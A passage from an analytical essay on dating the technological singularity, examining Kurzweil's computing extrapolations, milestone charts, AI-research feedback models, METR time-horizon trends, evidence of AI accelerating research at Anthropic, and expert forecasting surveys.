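Kurzweil used a larger figure for the brain. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), he explained that four approaches based on simulations of brain regions gave between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and he chose the top of the range to be conservative. One of the approaches was Moravec's. Another took the computing needed by a program that locates sounds, a job that involves at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, and multiplied it by a thousand. He also gave a figure of 10¹⁹ for simulating the brain's connections in detail, though he thought human-level intelligence would not require that much detail.

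On the trend in ordinary personal computers, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second in 2025. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought this forward to about 2020 by counting specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the internet, then added about a decade for the software. The date of 2029 for human-level AI therefore comes mostly from a judgement about how long scientists would take to understand the brain, since the hardware curve would already have passed the brain by then.

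The route to 2045 is longer. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it from the book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The computers made in a single year can therefore do at least 10²⁶ calculations a second.
3. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each also come to 10²⁶, so one year's production roughly equals all human brains together.
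4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10²⁶. One year's production is then about a billion times as powerful as all human brains.

Kurzweil puts the singularity at the fourth step. To reach it on his schedule, computing power per dollar would have to grow a billionfold in roughly 13 years, doubling about every five months. His own figures for the effect of errors imply a slower pace, a billionfold in 21 years, which would put the fourth step in the early 2050s. If computing power per dollar doubled once a year from the early 2030s, the fourth step would come in the early 2060s.

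A more basic problem is why the singularity should come at a billion times human brainpower, since an exponential curve has no special point. A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way's *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (2004) lists four levels from an earlier version of the forecast, all on the same trend:

| Computing power | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | $1,000 | 2023 |
| One human brain | one cent | 2037 |
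| All human brains | $1,000 | 2049 |
| All human brains | one cent | 2059 |

Someone could plausibly call any of these the singularity, and the trend alone cannot show which of them would change the world.

Kurzweil accepts that the curve is smooth, but replies that its effects depend on the level it has reached. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 connected computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Growth from 10 million to 80 million looks the same on a logarithmic graph, but it changed everyday life. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks smooth growth can't have dramatic effects, but it doesn't supply a date, because people learned only by living through it which level of internet use was transformative.

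AI Impacts suggests a more modest reading, in which the billionfold figure is an upper bound. If computing power can transform society at all, it should have done so by that point. For people who accept the rest of the argument, 2045 would then be the latest date for a singularity, and an earlier one would not be surprising.

Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but the description of what will happen in 2045 has changed. The publisher's description of the book gives a millionfold enhancement of people's own intelligence, replacing the billionfold comparison on his earlier book's website. The two figures measure different quantities, so they don't contradict each other.

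### Whether fast hardware is enough

Moravec's adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought in the early 1970s that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. He believed the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, a hardware trend is almost no help in predicting the date.

Moravec replied by citing the record of robot vision. A program could follow a white line with 1 million instructions a second, track patches of grey with 10 million, and follow a road with 100 million. Software that reads printed text had improved in the same way, and had begun to learn typefaces from examples once computers were fast enough. This is decent evidence that slow hardware had been holding researchers back. But the record ended at 10 billion instructions a second, a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure for the brain,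 and the abilities it covered were far simpler than writing a proof or running a company.

Producing an intelligent program may also take much more computing power than running one. Moravec expected factories to train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computers inside the robots, and then copy the results. If so, a computer that matches a brain is not powerful enough to create the software it needs. A company might still be able to afford the larger machine, because it needs to do the training only once and can sell many copies. The relevant price is then that of a training run, which has no obvious connection with $1,000.

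Kurzweil has never claimed that hardware alone is enough, and in Edge's *The Singularity* he called software the more controversial part of his forecast. He argues that the brain is proof that a solution exists, and that scientists can find it by working out how each of several hundred brain regions operates. He also argues that the solution can't be too complicated, because the human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes once compressed and the design of the brain must fit into less than that.

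The genome argument shows that a short recipe exists, but not how long people will take to discover it. A short recipe also works only under the right conditions, and a brain needs years of experience before it can do adult work. The forecast that scientists would finish by the late 2020s relies on brain scans and databases, which had been doubling about every year. The neuroscientist David Linden objected that Kurzweil was confusing collecting biological data with understanding biology. AI Impacts likewise points out that nobody had measured how fast the relevant understanding was growing, or shown that it would keep up with hardware.

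Companies built today's leading AI systems by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without first working out how each region of the brain operates. This counts against Kurzweil's route to the software. It fits Moravec's view better, since the networks became useful largely because researchers had much more computing power. Even so, matching a brain's computing power is not a natural threshold, because a machine could surpass people with fewer operations than a brain uses if its methods were better, or need many more if they were worse.

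### Extrapolating the gaps between milestones

In the milestone method, a forecaster lists major events in the history of life and technology, such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer, and measures the time between each event and the next. If these gaps shrink in a regular way, the remaining gaps add up to a finite time. The method requires no estimates about the brain.

Suppose that three successive gaps were 900, 300 and 100 years. Each is a third of the one before, so the next should be about 33 years, then 11, then 4. If g is the last observed gap and r is the ratio between successive gaps, the total time left after the last event is

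gr/(1 − r)

which here is 100 × (1/3)/(2/3), or 50 years. As with the shrinking doubling times of a hyperbola, infinitely many milestones would fit into those 50 years, so the method produces a finite-time singularity.

Kurzweil drew a chart of this kind, called "Countdown to Singularity", in his 2005 book. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time to the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line that runs from billions of years ago to the recent past.

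Critics suspected Kurzweil of choosing events that fitted, so he plotted 15 lists by other people, including ones based on the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The points scattered more widely but followed the same trend. The physicist Theodore Modis then combined identical or closely related events into 28 "canonical milestones", which again lay near a line.

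### Why the chart points to now

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line and found that it reached zero almost immediately. He wrote, "Seems to me that the Singularity should be right on our doorstep", and asked why Kurzweil put it 40 years away.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, took the objection further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. The chart measures time backwards from the present, so a line on which the gaps shrink to nothing has to end there. Kelly argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800.

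Kelly is nearly right, except that the last few points on a chart do carry information about the date. Suppose that a singularity is coming in 2045 and that each gap between milestones is a fifth of the time left until then. For an event a million years before Franklin's chart, the gap is about 200,000 years whether the countdown ends in 1800 or in 2045. For an event in 1700, the gap should be 69 years if the countdown ends in 2045, but only 20 if it ends in 1800. An accurate chart drawn in 1800 would therefore bend away from the straight line, but only in its last few points. The earlier points, which cover billions of years, make the line look impressive but add almost nothing to the forecast. The forecast depends on the last few points, for which it is hardest to say what counts as a milestone.

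The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber compiled his own list, which converged on about 2040, and suggested that the pattern might come from memory. People remember recent years in detail and compress the distant past, so their lists would have shrinking gaps even if important events had happened at a constant rate. If so, Franklin would have filled his last century with milestones that later historians left out, and his chart would have converged on 1800 after all.

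The 15 lists are a good defence against the charge that Kurzweil picked his own events, but they don't rule out Schmidhuber's explanation. Their compilers all lived at about the same time and relied on much the same historical record, so they would share any bias towards recent events. One could test his explanation with lists made in different centuries, or with a measure defined in advance, such as the number of years an invention takes to reach a quarter of the population.

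Kurzweil replied mainly by disowning the extrapolation. He told Drum that "it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot", and told Kelly that the charts show only that change has accelerated. To extend the trend, a forecaster should plot calendar time on a linear axis and only the gaps on a logarithmic one. But a straight line on that graph represents an exponential, which has no end date. If we accept Kurzweil's reply, the milestones provide no date, and 2045 depends entirely on the computing argument.

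Modis treated his 28 milestones as equally important jumps in complexity and fitted a logistic curve to them. He concluded instead that the pace of change was already close to its maximum and that future milestones would be further apart. He also argued that the "knee" of a curve looks very different if growth is logistic. If someone notices rapid growth when a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, the quantity can grow only another hundredfold, which is large but far less than a billionfold.

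It is hard to tell from the milestones whether growth is exponential or logistic, because the two curves look alike until growth starts to slow. Later events could help distinguish them if people agreed on which ones count as milestones. Someone who believes in acceleration can count the smartphone, gene editing and language models as three milestones within a few decades, while Modis could treat them as parts of a single milestone.

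### A Tuesday in 2034

In February 2026, a blog post gave the singularity an exact date again, this time from data on AI. Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but it explains its method unusually openly. Pedersen collected five measures:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models
- the number of tokens (pieces of text) that a dollar buys from a model
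- the time between major model releases
- the number of research papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour, meaning abilities that appear in AI systems without anyone designing them
- the share of code written by Copilot, an AI programming assistant

He fitted a hyperbola to each:

y = k/(t* − t) + c

Here t* is the date of the singularity, and k and c set the scale and starting level. For any proposed t*, a simple regression gives the best k and c, so a computer can try every date in a range and compare the fits.

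When Pedersen looked for the date that best fit all five measures together, the answer was always the latest date he allowed. This happened because most of his data were almost straight, and a hyperbola is almost straight when it is far from its end date. Since his search range had set the date, he tested each measure separately and kept it only if the fit was best at some finite date. Only the count of papers on emergence passed, and it gave Tuesday 18 July 2034.

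The other four measures had no influence on the date. After a reader found three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond. Copilot's share of code had only two data points, so a formula with two adjustable numbers could fit them perfectly whatever the date. Without the papers, the forecast returned to the edge of the range.

Pedersen concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them was speeding up. His conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because he took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting, and a straight line through logarithms means exponential growth. An exam score also can't approach infinity, because it stops at 100%.

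The half about excitement is more convincing, although the number of papers on emergence also depends on how many AI papers researchers write and on which words are fashionable. Pedersen says 2034 is when the present curve must break, either because something new happens or because the excitement levels off. Like the margin of error on the 1960 doomsday, his confidence interval assumes that a hyperbola is the right curve. His rule also discards any measure that fails to point to a singularity. With enough measures, one will probably curve the right way by chance.

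### AI as a series of waves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, used similar data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They modelled AI as a series of waves, each of which follows a logistic curve:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

For each wave i, aᵢ is the height it adds, mᵢ is the year when it grows fastest and wᵢ sets how long it lasts. Jin and colleagues fitted three waves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the current wave, based on deep learning, grew fastest in about 2024. Without a fundamental breakthrough, it would fade between 2035 and 2040, by which time there would be about twice as many systems as in 2023. A separate fit to the number of AI papers since 2008 gave similar dates. They concluded that a singularity was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

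Their data ended in 2023, slightly before the fitted peak, so the main curve was still accelerating then. The predicted slowdown depends on that acceleration having eased slightly, and on assuming that every wave has the same symmetrical shape.

The comparison with other formulas is also only partly decisive. Jin and colleagues scored each one with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers. Lower scores are better. For the total number of systems, the waves scored 168.55, far better than a simple exponential at 443.68 but almost the same as a "log-periodic power law" at 168.88. This last formula oscillates as it builds up to a critical date, and is best known from Sornette's work on stock-market bubbles. The difference of 0.33 is far too small to choose between them, so the main data set is about equally compatible with a curve that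 levels off and one that heads for a critical date. The waves did fit much better for systems built in universities, with a score of 86.80 against 156.55.

Counts of systems and papers also measure research activity, which may have little to do with how capable the systems become. If a few powerful models replaced hundreds of specialised ones, the count could level off even as AI progress sped up.

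Kurzweil could accept most of this model. He too describes technology as a series of S-shaped curves, in which transistors took over when vacuum tubes stopped improving and integrated circuits later replaced separate transistors. Unlike Jin and colleagues, he expects the next wave to arrive in time to keep overall growth exponential when the current one runs out. Jin and colleagues also expect another wave eventually, but they can't predict from their equation when it will start, because the equation needs three numbers for each wave, and those for the next wave have to come from data that don't exist yet.

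## Dates from models in which AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do some of the research, they could bring forward the discoveries that start the next wave of AI progress. Good's intelligence explosion relies on this feedback, and in a simple model one number determines whether progress keeps accelerating.

### The feedback model

Let A be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it can do on a given set of computers, and let R be all the research that has gone into it so far. The model assumes that

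A = R^r

The exponent r measures how much software improves as research accumulates. If r is 1, doubling the accumulated research doubles the quality of the software. If r is 0.5, doubling the quality takes four times as much accumulated research.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as good does twice as much research in a month, so

dR/dt = cA = cR^r

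where c is a constant. This is the hyperbolic equation again, with r in place of 1 + e, so R and A become infinite at a finite date if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

To see how much longer or shorter, note that doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and that research then goes twice as fast. Each doubling of A therefore takes

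2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes 0.89 times as long, or 10.7 months, and the one after that 9.5. The infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.891), or about 110 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Months until A is about 1,000 times higher | Months until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
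| 0.8 | 1.19 | 295 | never |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 120 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 75 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 52 | 58 |

If r is only 1.05, the finite date is about 31 years away instead of nine.

If r is 1.2, software is already a thousand times better almost three years before the finite date. The formula could therefore describe that improvement correctly and break down only afterwards.

### What researchers know about r

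Researchers estimate r from data on research done by people. If the efficiency of a type of software grew 1.5 times as fast as the accumulated research behind it, r was 1.5 for that software.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed this evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, and concluded that the feedback could overcome the diminishing returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also extend below it.

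A range that includes 1 doesn't give a usable date, since it allows anything from a finite-time singularity within a few years to no singularity. More historical data of the same kind may not narrow the range much, because the measures of research input and output are poor. For instance, a count of researchers leaves out the computers they used.

AI research needs computers because researchers learn a great deal from experiments. If the supply of chips is fixed, doubling the quality of the software may less than double the speed of research. Suppose research proceeds at a rate proportional to A^a, with a between 0 and 1. Then dR/dt is proportional to R^(ar), and growth is hyperbolic only if ar is above 1. With a = 0.7, r has to be above 1.43, so r = 1.2 no longer produces a singularity and r = 1.5 barely does. More chips would relax the limit, but the date would then also depend on how fast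 companies can make them.

Eth and Davidson considered this limit and the months it takes to train a new model from scratch, and thought developers might find ways around both. Those workarounds would have to keep improving, because with r at 1.5 the tenth doubling takes six weeks, which is too little time for a training run that lasts months.

We can't tell from past growth what will happen after AI takes over the research. Kendiukhov points out that one can always choose the constant in the equation to match the growth that human engineers achieved, whatever one assumes about the AI that replaces them. He suggests looking for signs of a gradual transition. If AI is already contributing enough to its own development, its capabilities should start to curve upwards on a logarithmic graph.

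### METR's time horizons

The best-known graph of this kind comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The graph plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group gets this number. Contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results:

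ln(p/(1 − p)) = b(ln h − ln d)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, d is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When d equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A model's horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

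In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month of 167 hours (log₂(167/16)) and 7.0 to reach a working year of 2,000 hours. The table shows when the trend would reach each length.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
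|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | late 2029 |

METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time is 89 days for models since 2024 and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months. Dror Poleg, using a later version of METR's results, reports 188 days for the whole series and 129 days since 2023. The choice of starting year therefore moves the projected date for year-long tasks by about two years.

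The dates in the table are estimates of when a model would complete half of a set of very long software tasks, not of when a singularity would occur. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it used. If the true horizon in March was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling time earlier.

### How reliable the trend is

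Errors in the human times have a fairly small effect on the forecast date. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times and for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

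Doublings of the time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the human time doubles. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

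Leading models had passed that easy stretch by early 2025, so the trend up to then may exaggerate how fast AI was improving. The easy stretch can't explain the growth that followed, when the leading horizon rose from about 50 minutes in early 2025 to at least 16 hours about a year later.

METR also tested whether the trend was hyperbolic. For models from early 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola or a straight line, so those data showed no sign of a finite-time singularity. But for most of that period, AI could not yet do much research. The doubling time has been shorter since 2024, as would happen if the trend were hyperbolic. The same would happen if a better training method sped up progress once and then left it at a new constant rate.

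### Benchmark tasks and real research

METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, whereas research often has neither. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, as Newsroom America reports. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but when AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

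These weaknesses matter for the feedback model because a researcher must decide which experiments are worth doing. Reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where results may take months.

The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. On real work, he finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR had acknowledged that an expert might do its tasks up to ten times faster than its contractors, but that would explain only part of the difference.

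If real work improves at the same rate as the benchmark, a 33-fold gap only delays the dates by five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam's more serious criticism is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies, so the delay keeps getting longer.

OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look better. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate for the longer tasks was higher than the March rate for the shorter ones. If the two sets of tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task that agents could do at a 23% success rate at least doubled in seven months. This is still progress, though perhaps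 slower than one doubling every four months.

The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's agents had a 50% horizon of a little under three hours in October. METR's March figure of 16 hours, projected to October at one doubling every four months, comes to about 54 hours, 18 times as long. I would give the company data more weight than the benchmark in predicting when AI can take over research, because the company data at least concern research that someone wanted done.

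Progress at OpenAI was also uneven. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users. If people still have to do the harder tasks, those tasks limit the pace of research, much like the "weak links" in Jones and Tonetti's analysis of automation.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

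Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Co-founder Jack Clark writes in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026) that the company's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Neither figure measures the pace of progress, because a team can write ten times as much code without a proportional increase in discoveries.

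Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of that pace, but outside researchers came close to finding one in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They spent 11 weeks on the question, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They examined test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

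The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026 to help from AI, and thought other causes had been more important in late 2025.

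Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's apparent acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

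The feedback model can turn the speed-up into a date. Whatever the value of r, A grows along each of the model's hyperbolas at a rate proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is the date when A becomes infinite. The ratio between growth rates in two periods therefore gives t*. The table compares average growth from March 2024 to October 2025 with average growth over the following year, taking the index as the logarithm of A.

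| Speed-up | Date when A becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2039 |
| 1.4 | mid-2029 |
| 1.9 | autumn 2027 |
| 2.9 | early 2027 |

METR did not make this calculation, and the results are not forecasts. They depend on the assumption that the loop was already running in early 2024 and caused all the later acceleration. A single jump to a new steady rate would fit a comparison of two periods just as well, and would give no date. Even if all the assumptions were right, the range of estimates would leave 12 years of uncertainty.

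The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. This partly conflicts with METR's conclusion, though METR was confident only in its finding about training compute. Anthropic could also have sped up by hiring more people or buying more chips for experiments. If so, progress could slow again when spending does, whereas help from AI would continue.

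Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates of that help. Indian Express reports that users of the company's most capable internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. These figures came from informal polls and interviews. Either the employees overestimated their gains, or something else, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, kept most of the gains from speeding up progress. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further acceleration over the next year.

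Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said "it’s hard to say exactly how much".

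METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

Taken together, this is fairly good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but weak evidence about how much. It doesn't yet show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner, as r above 1 requires.

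### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, has a more detailed model and updates its dates as new evidence appears.

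Its main milestone is the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The original model worked roughly as follows:

1. Choose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need.
2. Use METR's measurements to estimate the "effective compute" needed for that horizon, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in software.
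3. Forecast when the leading company will have that much, allowing for AI's help with the research.

The horizon in the first step is a judgement, because nobody has seen an Automated Coder, and the gap between benchmarks and real work makes it especially hard to judge. If the right figure is ten times higher, reaching it takes another 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at four months each.

The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) added revenue and "uplift" (how much AI speeds up people's work) as evidence. These make the model less dependent on METR's graph. They also made the model's creators somewhat more confident, though their dates became only slightly earlier.

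Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had already moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first-quarter update, and his colleague Eli Lifland made a similar shift. Moving the median by about a year and a half in three months may have been a sensible response to new evidence, but it shows how uncertain the median is.

METR's November assessment prompted another update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz interprets the project as giving at least an even chance that a later milestone, an AI that can fully automate AI research, will arrive in 2027. He puts the chance a little under 50%. If nobody deliberately slowed development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. The AI researcher Paul Christiano went further, predicting very rapid progress very soon and a possible AI takeover within 6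 to 12 months.

Mowshowitz criticises people who changed their forecasts sharply after the assessment, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar acceleration for months. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September. On that view, forecasts jumped more because forecasters had ignored earlier evidence than because AI had suddenly changed.

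Fully automated AI research would still not be a singularity by Vinge's or Kurzweil's definition. If r were 1.5, progress would keep accelerating after full automation until it reached some limit. If r were 0.8, research would speed up when AI took it over, but each later doubling would take longer than the one before.

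## What researchers, forecasters and the public say in surveys

Most surveys ask when AGI or "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will arrive, and hardly any ask for the year of a singularity. Definitions of HLMI vary, but all describe machines that can do most or all of the work people do. To get a singularity date from the answers, a reader must also estimate what happens after such machines exist and how long it takes.

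### The questions closest to a singularity

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about both steps since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the results of the first survey, which was sent to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 replied. The survey said that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

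The survey asked researchers how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. According to the argument, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. Of the respondents, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". The median answer was still "about even" in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, and in 2023.

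That question contains no date. A researcher could accept the argument and still expect people to be doing most research in 2150. Two other pairs of questions do involve timing, because they ask about the world two years and 30 years after HLMI arrives. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the median probabilities from three editions of the survey:

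| Event | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological progress is dramatically faster 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The answers barely changed in seven years, even though language models advanced in that time from systems that could produce a few coherent sentences to GPT-4. Researchers seem to have treated that progress as evidence about when HLMI would arrive, but not about what would happen afterwards.

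If each probability in the 2023 column rises steadily between the second and thirtieth years after HLMI, it reaches 50% after 16 years for dramatically faster progress and after about 24 years for vastly superhuman AI. In the same survey, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, so the two events would come in about 2063 and 2071. These dates are rough because medians don't strictly add up and different random groups of researchers answered the different questions. Someone who uses Vinge's definition could arguably use 2047 as the date, because a machine that beats people at every task is already a greater-than-human mind.

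A more serious problem with adding a lag to the HLMI date is that it assumes HLMI comes before the acceleration. In the feedback models, acceleration begins when AI takes over AI research, which is only one of the tasks that HLMI must be able to do. If AI can do that research before it can do the other tasks, the acceleration could start before HLMI and make HLMI arrive much sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people who were unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The panel rates AI's future impact on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers answers from April and May 2026, experts gave an average probability of 11% that AI would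 be at level 10 in 2040, and superforecasters gave 8.5%. This is about as close as any of these surveys comes to a dated probability for Kurzweil's singularity, although an enormous impact need not involve accelerating progress.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers. The researchers broadly agreed that AI would get better at coding, then mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which is the period a singularity forecast has to estimate.

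### Dates for human-level AI

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom collected 170 responses to a survey about when a machine would be able to do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that such a machine would exist by around 2040 to 2050, and a 75% chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh questioned how well these 170 respondents represented the field. Only 29 were among the hundred most cited authors in AI, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI). People who attend such a conference presumably think AGI is feasible. Walsh's own survey covered a wider range of specialists and used almost the same demanding definition as AI Impacts. Its median dates were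 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists.

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times with nearly identical questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives a 50% chance of machines that can do all tasks (HLMI), and the same for machines that can do all occupations.

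| Survey year | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
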